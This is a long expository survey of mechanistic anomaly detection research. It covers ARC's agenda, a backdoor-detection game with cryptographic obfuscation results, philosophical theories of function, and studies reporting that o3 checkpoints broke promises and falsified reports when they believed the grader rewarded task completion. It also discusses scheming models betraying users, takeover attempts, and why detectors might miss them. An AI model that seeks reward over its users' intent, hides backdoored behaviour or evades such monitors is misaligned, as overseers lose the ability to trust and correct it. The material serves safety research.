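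The translation can be simple, such as "neuron 3 is the first gate". Often it is linear, so it can mix neurons in fixed proportions, as rotating a set of axes does. The definition does not require the translation to be simple or linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that performs a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task.

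The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps. The paper argues that most of these assumptions hold at least approximately for real language models.

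The rough reason is that a layer's activations identify the input exactly, so a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and select activations that make the network produce the same output. The translation then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

Two programs for OR illustrate the problem this would cause for a detector. One checks x1 first, outputs 1 if x1 is 1, and otherwise outputs x2. The other does the same with x1 and x2 swapped. On the trusted input (1,1), both get their 1 from the first check. On (1,0), the program that starts with x1 gets its 1 from the first check, as before, but the program that starts with x2 gets its 1 from the second step, which never happened on trusted inputs. Any network that computes OR and meets the assumptions implements both programs, so (1,0) is both normal and anomalous.

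Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They tested for an algorithm that determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. The language models they examined had 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones ever learned the task. With a nonlinear translation, the algorithm matched perfectly even in untrained models with random weights.

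Linear translations gave more believable results. They came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-weight model was fully trained, and they tracked its actual ability more closely during training. The researchers' intuition is that this favors the linear translation, but they could not justify it formally. If a network stores some of its information nonlinearly, as several studies suggest, a linear translation would miss that information. The researchers conclude that no principled rule exists for how complicated a translation may be.

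One encouraging result is that a nonlinear translation failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names it had not been trained on. They suggest requiring explanations to work on new cases, which would exclude translations that merely memorize. This requirement is hard to apply in mechanistic anomaly detection, because the detector is meant to flag new inputs on which the usual explanation fails. Researchers would need a separate set of new inputs that they know to be normal.

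*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar dispute among neuroscientists about linear translations between brain activity and computational models, which some find too permissive and others too strict. The paper notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. If none does, researchers would lose little by using only linear translations.

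*Parasite Features* (2026) suggests that the restriction would not be enough. It gives conditions under which even a linear translation can combine causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the researchers could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too limited for some of the harder tasks, but more flexible linear translations made such false findings more likely.

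*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding changes does not by itself determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. That also requires dividing the network into separate blocks and assigning each variable to one of them. An engineer who wants an alarm to point to a mechanism's location in the network needs this division.

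### Verdicts from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues wrote that mechanistic anomaly detection had no "well-defined problem statement", because people decide by intuition what counts as an anomaly. They thought finding a definition was arguably the biggest part of the problem. In the meantime, they proposed collecting example problems where the right answer seems clear, such as planted backdoors, and testing detectors on them.

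A reader of their proposal suggested an example that shows the limits of intuition. Researchers can find a string of text that makes a language model answer 170 to any arithmetic problem. If the problem is 78 + 92, the model answers correctly with or without the string, but presumably for different reasons. The reply was that this does seem anomalous, but that when the forced answer is correct, it might be hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributed, because the model may also have added the numbers.

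ARC's 2026 overview admits that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. It calls the hope behind the method sensible when phrased in English, but says that nobody has provided serious evidence for it. Its author cannot explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. ARC also lacks a clear definition of "mechanistic", although it has examples of what the word should exclude.

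For example, suppose we want to know what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, and 60 of 100 randomly chosen ones do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimate starts from 50%, on the assumption that even and odd are equally likely and that different numbers are unrelated. Because this estimate doesn't assume that unexamined numbers resemble the examined ones, the 100 results change it only for those 100 numbers, which moves the total by about one part in 100 million.

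ARC conjectures that, for random networks of any architecture, some mechanistic method estimates their behavior at least as well as sampling. ARC already has an algorithm that often beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure that a method designed for random weights would need to take into account.

ARC's current idea for describing this structure also bears on the choice of reference class. It uses sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which a given object is typical. A random string has low sophistication because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can describe, even though no short program can reproduce the string itself. A trained network is very unusual among networks with random weights, but it may be typical of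 some other population that a program can describe. Researchers would then need to find the reference class rather than assume one. ARC calls its thoughts on this half-baked and does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example.

Paul Christiano was more confident in a 2026 reply to the former researcher who had described obstacles in the agenda. One obstacle was deciding how much to explain. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did, and its weights contain no deeper reason. But an explanation is useless for detecting deception if it also treats "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a basic fact. At the other extreme, the search for explanations might waste effort deriving the theory of gravity from falling apples and the Moon's orbit, a connection the model never made.

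Christiano replied that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept only facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". "This model always behaves nicely" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

ARC used to think in terms of a single estimator, G(X|π), which estimates a quantity X with the help of an explanation π. It now imagines a family of them,

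G_m(X|π)

where m is the amount of computation available. If X is a random quantity, π can be empty. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for one explanation of roughly the same size that helps to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question may need some additional advice, about as long as the question itself. The explanation would describe all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would deal with unstructured details by spending more computation. ARC would no longer have to decide in advance which details deserve an explanation.

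If this works, it would settle several of the questions in the table at the start. One explanation would cover many behaviors, and the computing budget would set the level of detail. But it would not determine what a sub-explanation may leave out. A complete explanation of the OR circuit includes the fact that its gate is an OR, which explains the outputs on (1,0) and (1,1) equally well. To decide whether (1,0) is unusual, somebody still has to choose whether to explain the output by the gate or by its two wires.

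## When can an anomaly be defined exactly, and can it then be detected?

The OR gate and its trusted inputs do not determine whether (1,0) is an anomaly. The question has an exact answer only if something outside the network supplies the right output. Researchers have studied two such settings. In one, a slower, trusted model supplies the right output. In the other, an attacker has altered a function, and the right output is what the original function would have given.

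### A slow model that people trust

ARC often works on a simplified problem called Safe Distillation, which involves two models, T and U. T is trustworthy but slow, because it answers each question through a long chain of written reasoning. U has learned to do the same tasks much faster, but its developers worry that it gives good answers only during training. If both models answer yes or no, an anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from T's. Suppose U controls the door with the guard's desk and the badge reader. To find out whether unlocking on (1,0) is an anomaly, we run T on the same input and compare the answers. The result doesn't depend on whether we explain U's output by the gate or by its wires, and an unusual mechanism that gives T's answer is not an anomaly.

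This definition is only as good as T. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* notes that using a slow trusted model to detect catastrophic actions tacitly assumes the model stays trustworthy over long runs. People may have good reason to trust T on short tasks, but T may have to run for a very long time, with many copies debating one another, and it is less clear that they can trust the result.

The detector has to run in about the same time as U. If a much slower detector were acceptable, the developers could run T on every input and would not need U. If T takes ten minutes per answer and U takes one second, U can give 86,400 answers a day, of which T can check 144. Spot checks would expose a U that is often wrong. But if U acts against its developers' interests only once, the chance that T checks that answer is 1 in 600.

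A fast detector might be possible. U learned to produce T's answers, so the information needed to predict them should be somewhere inside U, even when U outputs something else. ARC's rough idea was to find the parts of U that play the same role as parts of T and read the prediction from them.

The former ARC researcher who wrote about the obstacles doubts that this can work, and gives chess as an example. Let T be minimax, an algorithm that considers every line of play to the end of the game and picks the best move against perfect play. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead means considering 30^10 lines of play, or about 590 trillion. A fast chess network computes nothing like this, so most of the values in minimax have no counterpart in the network, although the two often choose the same move. The researcher cannot imagine explaining this agreement by matching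 parts of the network to parts of minimax, or using such a match to notice when the network plays badly on purpose.

Less extreme cases look similar. U may answer in a single pass while T reasons at length, searches the web and consults people. They then agree partly because of what is on the internet. T defines the anomaly in all these cases, but it may not help anyone build the detector.

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano describes a different approach to chess that does not match parts. He thinks a good explanation of a chess network should let us estimate its chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing out many games. If the network stops trying to win in certain positions, the estimate should be lower there, even though the explanation never uses the word "trying". He expects such an explanation to be about as hard to find as one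 for a language model.

### The backdoor game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both work with functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. The functions all belong to a class F, such as the circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
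2. A random draw from D gives the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input from D, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on more inputs from D, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

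The defender gets a particular input to check because finding a backdoor from the model alone may be infeasible. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cites a 2022 result in which cryptographers planted a backdoor that no efficient test could find, even with full access to the model.

If attackers could choose the trigger, they would always win. They would pick two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which the two differ as the trigger, and no one could tell which function was the original.

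The rule that the attacker chooses f before seeing x* also matters. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one 10-bit string and 0 on the other 1,023, and that D makes all strings equally likely. An attacker who saw x* first could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random string, which would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a single random string, together with an unrelated random input. Under the actual rules, f is fixed before x* is drawn, so f* must output 1 on x* unless f already does. A defender who raises an alarm whenever the output is 1 therefore wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

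### How rare the backdoor has to be

Without a time limit, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the VC dimension of F. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, it contains a function that outputs those values. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class in the last example has d = 1, because its functions can output either 0 or 1 on a single string, but none of them outputs 1 on two strings. For neural networks, according to ARC, d is similar to the number of weights.

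Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, except that neither bound falls below ½. For a class with d = 1,000, this gives:

| Largest share of inputs on which f* may differ (ε) | The best defender wins at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
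| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The upper bound comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes d inputs that the class F shatters, gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The original function has random values on the d − 1 rare inputs. If the trigger is one of these, the attacker flips only the value there. Because F shatters the inputs, it contains the resulting function. That function's values on the rare inputs are also random, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is a rare input with probability (d − 1)ε, and in that case the defender guesses wrong half the time.

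The lower bound comes from a defense that predicts what the original function would output. The defender runs the given function on a random sample of inputs, learns a rule from the results, and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with many new samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the given function's output on that input.

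The samples must be large enough to learn from, but small enough to miss most of the inputs on which f* differs from f. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1 in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered value, and the vote makes such samples harmless if there are enough samples overall. The learned rule predicts wrongly at most 0.5% of the time (d divided by the sample size), and the proof uses this to bound the overall failure rate at 1.5%.

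This defense uses the function's behavior on ordinary inputs as the reference, as ordinary anomaly detection does, without examining the function's internals. It works because a function that differs from f so rarely must be unusual for its class, while the learned rules are more typical. Christiano and colleagues also describe a defense that averages over functions close to the given one, with a slightly weaker guarantee. They think it might take less computation to approximate for real networks, for example by making small random changes to the weights.

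### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in this proof takes time that grows exponentially with n. A practical defender needs one that runs in polynomial time, meaning no faster growth than some fixed power of n. A class is "efficiently defendable" if a polynomial-time method can win with any desired confidence once ε is small enough.

One way to make the defense efficient is to replace its slow learning method with a fast one. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a rule that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. For any such class, the same voting defense runs in polynomial time, so the class is also efficiently defendable.

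The reverse is not true, because a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Suppose F consists of 2^n random functions. Nobody can learn one of these from examples in polynomial time, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is contrived, and they do not know of a natural class with the same property.

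Defense is faster than learning for decision trees, which are a natural class of functions. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until the path ends at a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the bits checked on the path that the suspicious input takes.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and f* may differ from f on fewer than 1 in 100 million inputs. The defender raises an alarm if the tree tested 14 or more different bits. A random input has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching any given leaf that deep, so with at most 100 leaves, it sets off the alarm less than 1% of the time. If a trigger's path in f tests fewer than 14 bits, its path in f* must test at least 14. This is because every input that follows the trigger's path in both trees has an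 altered output, and if both paths were short, there would be more of these inputs than the limit allows. The defender therefore wins at least 99% of the time after examining a single run.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its output on this particular input. It needs no examples of normal behavior, but the proof requires uniformly random inputs.

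Similar ideas can fail for other kinds of function. One might check each gate of a logical formula for a combination of inputs that it rarely receives. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which for four bits is

f = x4 x3

f* = ((x1 ∨ x4 x2) x2 ∨ x4 x3) x3

where writing two terms side by side means AND, and ∨ means OR. The two formulas differ only on the input 1110. In f*, and in longer versions of it, every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. But f* is equivalent to

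x1 x2 x3 ∨ x4 x3

and in this form the backdoor is the term x1 x2 x3, which is rarely 1. With 21 bits, the corresponding term is 1 for only about one input in a million. A detector that examines gates would catch the backdoor in one version of the formula and miss it in the other, although both compute the same function.

### When obfuscation hides the trigger

Circuits can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly. Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of polynomial-size circuits (those whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n) is not efficiently defendable. Such circuits are roughly as expressive as neural networks. The proof depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

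An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell in polynomial time which of them a rewritten version came from. A puncturable pseudorandom function uses a secret key K to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. Whoever holds K can make a "punctured" key that works on every input except one and gives no useful information about the output on that one.

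The attacker obfuscates the pseudorandom circuit and uses it as f. After seeing x*, the attacker builds a second circuit that uses the punctured key on every input except x*, where it returns a hard-coded wrong output. The attacker then obfuscates this circuit to get f*. The two functions differ only on x*, one of 2^n inputs.

The defender fails because f can be changed into f* in two steps, each of which is hard to detect. In the first step, the attacker replaces K with the punctured key and writes the correct output for x* into the circuit. This changes no output, so the obfuscator hides it. In the second step, the attacker flips the output written in for x*. To notice this, the defender would have to know the correct output, which the punctured key does not reveal. The trigger doesn't help the defender either, because it is a random input like any other. A polynomial-time defender can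 therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game. Suppose n is 100 and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class. The VC dimension d is then at most a million and ε is 1/2^100, so the chance of losing, which is at most 15dε, is below 1 in 10^22. The anomaly has an exact definition, and the circuit's description contains enough information to find it, but no efficient method can extract that information. So even an exact definition of an anomaly in a neural network would not guarantee that anyone could detect it from the weights.

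It is not known exactly which classes allow efficient defense. Christiano and colleagues ask, for instance, whether circuits with only a few layers of gates are efficiently defendable.

### Changing the rules

Other papers study related problems with different rules. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), the attacker may choose the triggers but not the distribution of inputs, so neither version is simply harder than the other. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove backdoors without detecting them, using only the model's outputs. Christiano and colleagues note that it gives efficient defenses for functions close to linear or polynomial.

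*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the function only through the labels of poisoned training data. If training on such data installs a rule for recognizing triggers, training has learned that rule from examples, and a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by repeating the procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that nobody can learn efficiently.

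Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognized new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In a harder version, the rule used a sum of all the numbers, multiplied by secret weights and taken modulo 1,024. The attacker's models largely memorized their training examples, but both the attacker's and the defender's models performed at chance on new lists.

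The obfuscation barrier therefore does not apply to backdoors that enter only through labels. But the defender needs labeled examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to a model's weights alone does not provide them. People looking for deceptive alignment would not normally have such examples.

ARC designed its game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function stands for a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function for a deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The analogy is weakest in its random trigger, because a deceptive model would decide when to stop cooperating by reasoning about its situation, for example about whether it is still in training. The voting defense is also less promising against deceptive alignment, because it trains new models, and ARC expects these could become deceptive for the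 same reasons as the original. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit, but notes that trained networks are already hard to understand in an informal sense.

### The training history as a design record

In the circuit example, anyone who had watched the attacker at work would know the key K. They could compute the original function's output on the suspicious input, compare it with the output of the circuit they received, and win the game. In 2024, ARC suggested studying a version in which the defender gets a record of the attacker's computation, to reflect developers' ability to observe a network's whole training process.

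According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC's general plan by early 2025 was to build an explanation of a network in parallel with its training. In its 2026 overview, ARC proposes getting around obfuscation by monitoring the training process. Software would identify each new structure as it enters the weights and turn it into advice for an algorithm that estimates how the network behaves. Developers would use this algorithm to estimate how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe, then train the network to lower that estimate.

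The advice has to include everything relevant that the network has learned. Suppose a network has learned that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and people do not know this. An estimator that lacked this fact would not flag a plan to produce the chemical. Cryptographic arguments suggest that extracting all such facts from a trained network may be infeasible, but ARC thinks it is probably possible to collect them as the network learns them.

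The resulting history could partly replace an engineer's drawings, because it would describe the network's parts from a source other than the finished weights. It would also contain much more than the records aviation engineers keep of data and software versions, since it would describe the computation that training added. But people might not be able to read it. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as incomprehensible as the network itself, so an algorithm would have to use it. The history would also record only what training produced, including any deception, whereas a drawing shows what the designer wanted.

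A complete record is easy to keep in principle. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network. But using this record means repeating the training. ARC speculates that a useful record might also include a series of longer programs that run faster and each give some of the same information.

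Most of what the plan requires does not exist yet. ARC has no general way to recognize structure, write it down, or use it once somebody has pointed it out. Its case for watching training rests on an informal argument, not a theorem about the game. ARC's methods that outperform sampling, such as the one in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), are for networks with random weights. The plan requires estimators that remain accurate as training proceeds, but Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain the networks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained networks.

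ARC is betting that finding an explanation for a behavior is not much harder than training the model to produce it. Christiano puts the odds of this at less than 50-50, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach fails, he expects that ARC will quite possibly know within 6 to 12 months.

The recording would also have to start when training does. A company might build its new system by further training a model from several years ago, when nobody was keeping such a record. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* suggests this could make the plan unworkable, unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

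## Does the usual mechanism count as the correct one?

Suppose researchers could identify exactly which mechanism a network uses on its trusted inputs and detect every departure from it. They would have a precise reference, but unlike an engineer's drawing, it would describe only what the network usually does, not what it should do. Philosophers of biology have long discussed the similar problem of how a heart can fail even though nobody designed it.

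### Typical, selected and intended functions

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, says that a theory of function must account for three things. First, a nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only the first of these is its function. Second, saying what a part is for can explain why the part exists. Third, a part can have a function it is unable to perform, as a broken arm does. Philosophers call functions "normative" because of this third feature. Garson adds that the word here means only that a part can malfunction and has nothing to do with values.

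One possible standard is what is typical. In Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory, the function of an organ is roughly what organs of that kind typically contribute to survival and reproduction in a reference class, such as people of the same age and sex. The situation also matters, since a pulse of 150 is normal during a race but not during sleep. Justin Garson and a colleague revised the theory to cover such cases in *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance* (2011). One problem with a standard based on typical function is that it counts a defect as normal if nearly everyone has it.

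Ruth Millikan bases functions on history instead. Roughly, a part has a function if it is a copy of earlier parts that did the same thing, and it exists because they did. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that is too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that accounts without history cannot deal adequately with such parts. This kind of function, usually called a selected function, does not depend on how often a part succeeds. Very few sperm cells ever fertilize an egg, but fertilizing eggs is still their function. Millikan's "Normal" explanation describes how earlier copies performed the function when they succeeded, however rarely that was.

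Garson extends the idea of selected functions to selection within one lifetime. If an animal tries several actions and only pulling a lever brings food, it will pull the lever more often, and bringing food becomes the function of that behavior. Connections between neurons can acquire functions in a similar way. When researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens, most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, even after the cover came off. Covering both eyes did not have this effect, so the connections from the open eye must have been displacing those from the covered eye. The surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because that is why they survived.

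For tools and circuits, the usual standard is what the designer intended. A gate in the adder has the function its designer gave it, even if every copy ever made does something else.

### Does training give mechanisms a function?

Some philosophers have applied the idea of selected functions to neural networks. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), training is a form of artificial selection, and the function of a pattern of weights is its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback can determine what counts as success, as natural selection can.

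These functions may have little to do with what developers want. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière that training selects how a model responds to its inputs. Early training usually rewards only predicting missing words, which does not obviously give the model a function involving the world outside the text. Later training, which pushes the model's outputs to agree with the facts, might do so. Functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. Similarly, a mechanism that training first kept because it predicted text could acquire another function in later training.

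It is debatable whether all training counts as selection. According to *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012), a part has a function only if it won out over rivals in the same population. One reason for this condition is Boorse's counterexample of a hose that leaks a gas, knocking out any scientist who tries to repair it. The leak persists because of this effect, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Garson also denies that neurons create a function merely by strengthening a connection whenever they fire together.

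Reinforcement learning meets the condition fairly well, since it makes rewarded outputs more frequent and others less frequent. An ordinary training step, which slightly adjusts all the weights of a single network, looks more like strengthening a connection than selecting among competing alternatives. Garson also offers the theory only for biological functions.

In Millikan's theory, a new structure can derive its function from the device that produced it. A chameleon may produce a skin pattern that no chameleon has ever had, but the pattern's function is still camouflage, because that is the pigment mechanism's function. A mechanism in a network might derive a function from the training algorithm in the same way. Garson objects that it can be unclear which device a structure derives its function from. The brain area that recognizes written words, for instance, might derive its function from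 a mechanism for recognizing shapes, for communicating, or for tracking correlations. Roloff replies in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that such criticism misunderstands Millikan's theory, and that every theory of selected functions needs derived ones.

Garson's difficulty is practical for neural networks. The training algorithm's function could be to lower the loss or to produce the assistant the company wants. If the loss rewards a bad answer, the mechanism behind that answer works correctly under the first interpretation and malfunctions under the second.

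### Which standard do trusted inputs supply?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in which typical and intended behavior differ. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. If the coin were moved, the agent would ignore it and still run to the right.

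| Standard | Reason | Is running right correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | The agent has always run to the right | Yes |
| Selected | Past runs earned a reward, but they all both went right and reached the coin | Unclear |
| Intended | The researchers wanted the agent to collect the coin | No |

A detector that used the original levels as its trusted inputs would not flag the agent's reason for running to the right, because that mechanism is the usual one on those levels. The reference therefore sets a standard of what is typical, and the researchers' intentions affect it only through their choice of inputs. They can leave out levels where the agent misses the coin, but on the levels they keep, they accept whatever mechanism produced the good result.

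The reference does not supply selected functions either. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes Donald Davidson's Swampman, a creature that forms by chance and matches a human molecule for molecule. It has no evolutionary history, so its heart would have no selected function. Similarly, if a network's weights were random numbers that matched those of a trained network, its weights would have no selected functions. But a detector would get the same reference from both networks, because ARC's mechanistic explanations use only the weights and the inputs.

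People also use "normal" in a non-statistical sense, as when they say that hammers normally have metal heads. The philosopher Bernhard Nickel proposed that a feature is normal for a kind of thing if the right sort of explanation accounts for it. ARC's phrase "the normal reason" may suggest something similar. However, *The Explanatory Link Account of Normality* points out that it is hard to say which explanations are of the right sort without arguing in a circle. ARC's rule avoids this difficulty by accepting any reason that accounts for a large enough share of the trusted behavior, so it remains a statistical standard. It will give the wrong answer if a bad mechanism is common on the trusted inputs or a good one is missing from them.

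### When the usual reason is a bad one

One reader of ARC's proposal shared Filan's doubts about deceptive alignment and objected that the method seems to assume the model is already aligned. A deceptive model that wants to produce as many paperclips as possible cooperates during training and later attempts a takeover, both for that reason. A detector tolerant enough to accept new situations would therefore accept the takeover too. The reader suggested that measurement tampering is an easier problem, because there the detector needs to track only the reasons for the sensor readings, not the model's motives.

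The former ARC researcher who wrote about obstacles in the agenda describes a dilemma in defining "the usual reasons". A narrow definition will cause many false alarms in harmless new situations. Under a broad one, a scheming model's betrayal could count as usual, because the model does everything for the same reason, to gain power in the long term. The model may also have committed small acts of sabotage during training that nobody noticed, in which case its later betrayal would not be entirely new. The researcher never understood why ARC believes a definition between these two has to exist.

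ARC answers, as Xu does in his reply to Filan, that a more detailed explanation would still register the change. In the discussion of ARC's proposal, Paul Christiano considers a model that decides on each input whether to tell the truth or betray its users. On the trusted inputs it always decides to tell the truth, so a sub-explanation can replace this step with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still account for the trusted behavior. If the model later lies that the diamond will stay in the vault, the sub-explanation predicts an honest answer, and the detector flags the input.

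Erik Jenner gives a similar answer. He grants that the model cooperates and betrays for partly the same reason, which is to pursue its own goals. But he thinks a good explanation should also cover why the model expects a particular output to serve those goals. During an attempted takeover, part of the reason is that the model believes it can succeed, which it never believed in training. Jenner finds it scary that the model would already be scheming on the trusted inputs, and he would rely on such a detector alone only if he were very confident in it.

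Both replies require that the decisive step always had the same result on the trusted inputs. Suppose people assume that bad reasons account for at most 1 in 1,000 trusted cases in which the model says the diamond is safe, but the model was lying in 2 of every 1,000. A sub-explanation that fixes the decision at "tell the truth" accounts for only 99.8% of these cases, below the required 99.9%. Every acceptable sub-explanation must then include the possibility of lying, so the detector would also accept later lies.

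As Xu acknowledged, this approach can also cause false alarms. An honest model that had always kept the vault locked would set one off the first time it let in firefighters.

Ramana Kumar described how the usual reason could be bad without any deception. The network's concept of an object staying in place may have agreed with ours only on the trusted inputs, so the usual explanation could still apply when the diamond is gone. Christiano could not see how this would happen in detail and asked for concrete examples. He acknowledged that ARC's approach depends on a "fuzzier philosophical claim" that if every small explanation of the trusted behavior also applies to a new input, the model does not know that anything strange is happening.

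Kumar suspected that this claim only defines what it means for a model to know something, so no example could refute it. Christiano disagreed, because researchers could look for cases where a model clearly seems to know the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them. Researchers could also test a finished detector on backdoors and sensor tampering.

### What reinforcement learning reinforced in o3

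Current AI systems do unintended things to score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists examples such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, training on the test set, and playing down problems. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a tendency that could cause such behavior. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs.

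If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one do the same things. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained a model on them. In one set of documents, the grader prefers Python programs that build lists with a compact expression called a comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

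(share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

If the shares were 80% and 30%, the gap in the grader's favor would be 50 percentage points. The documents have to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because otherwise a model that tries to please users might use comprehensions because it assumes users share the grader's taste. The researchers also left the preferences out of the prompt, since a model might recognize the test and do what it expects the evaluators want to see.

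The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points during reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the grader was set against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between the other three changed comparatively little.

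Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
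|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who collected trusted inputs from those runs would see a mostly honest model, although its honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

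A detector might still flag a change in that belief. If the grader rewarded honesty on every trusted input, a sub-explanation could treat the belief as fixed, and it would fail on the first input where the model believed something else. But reinforcement learning uses many tasks whose graders reward different things. If the trusted inputs include these tasks, the model's beliefs about the grader may explain so much of the variation in its behavior that every acceptable sub-explanation would have to include them. The detector would then classify a broken promise as something the model did for its usual reason.

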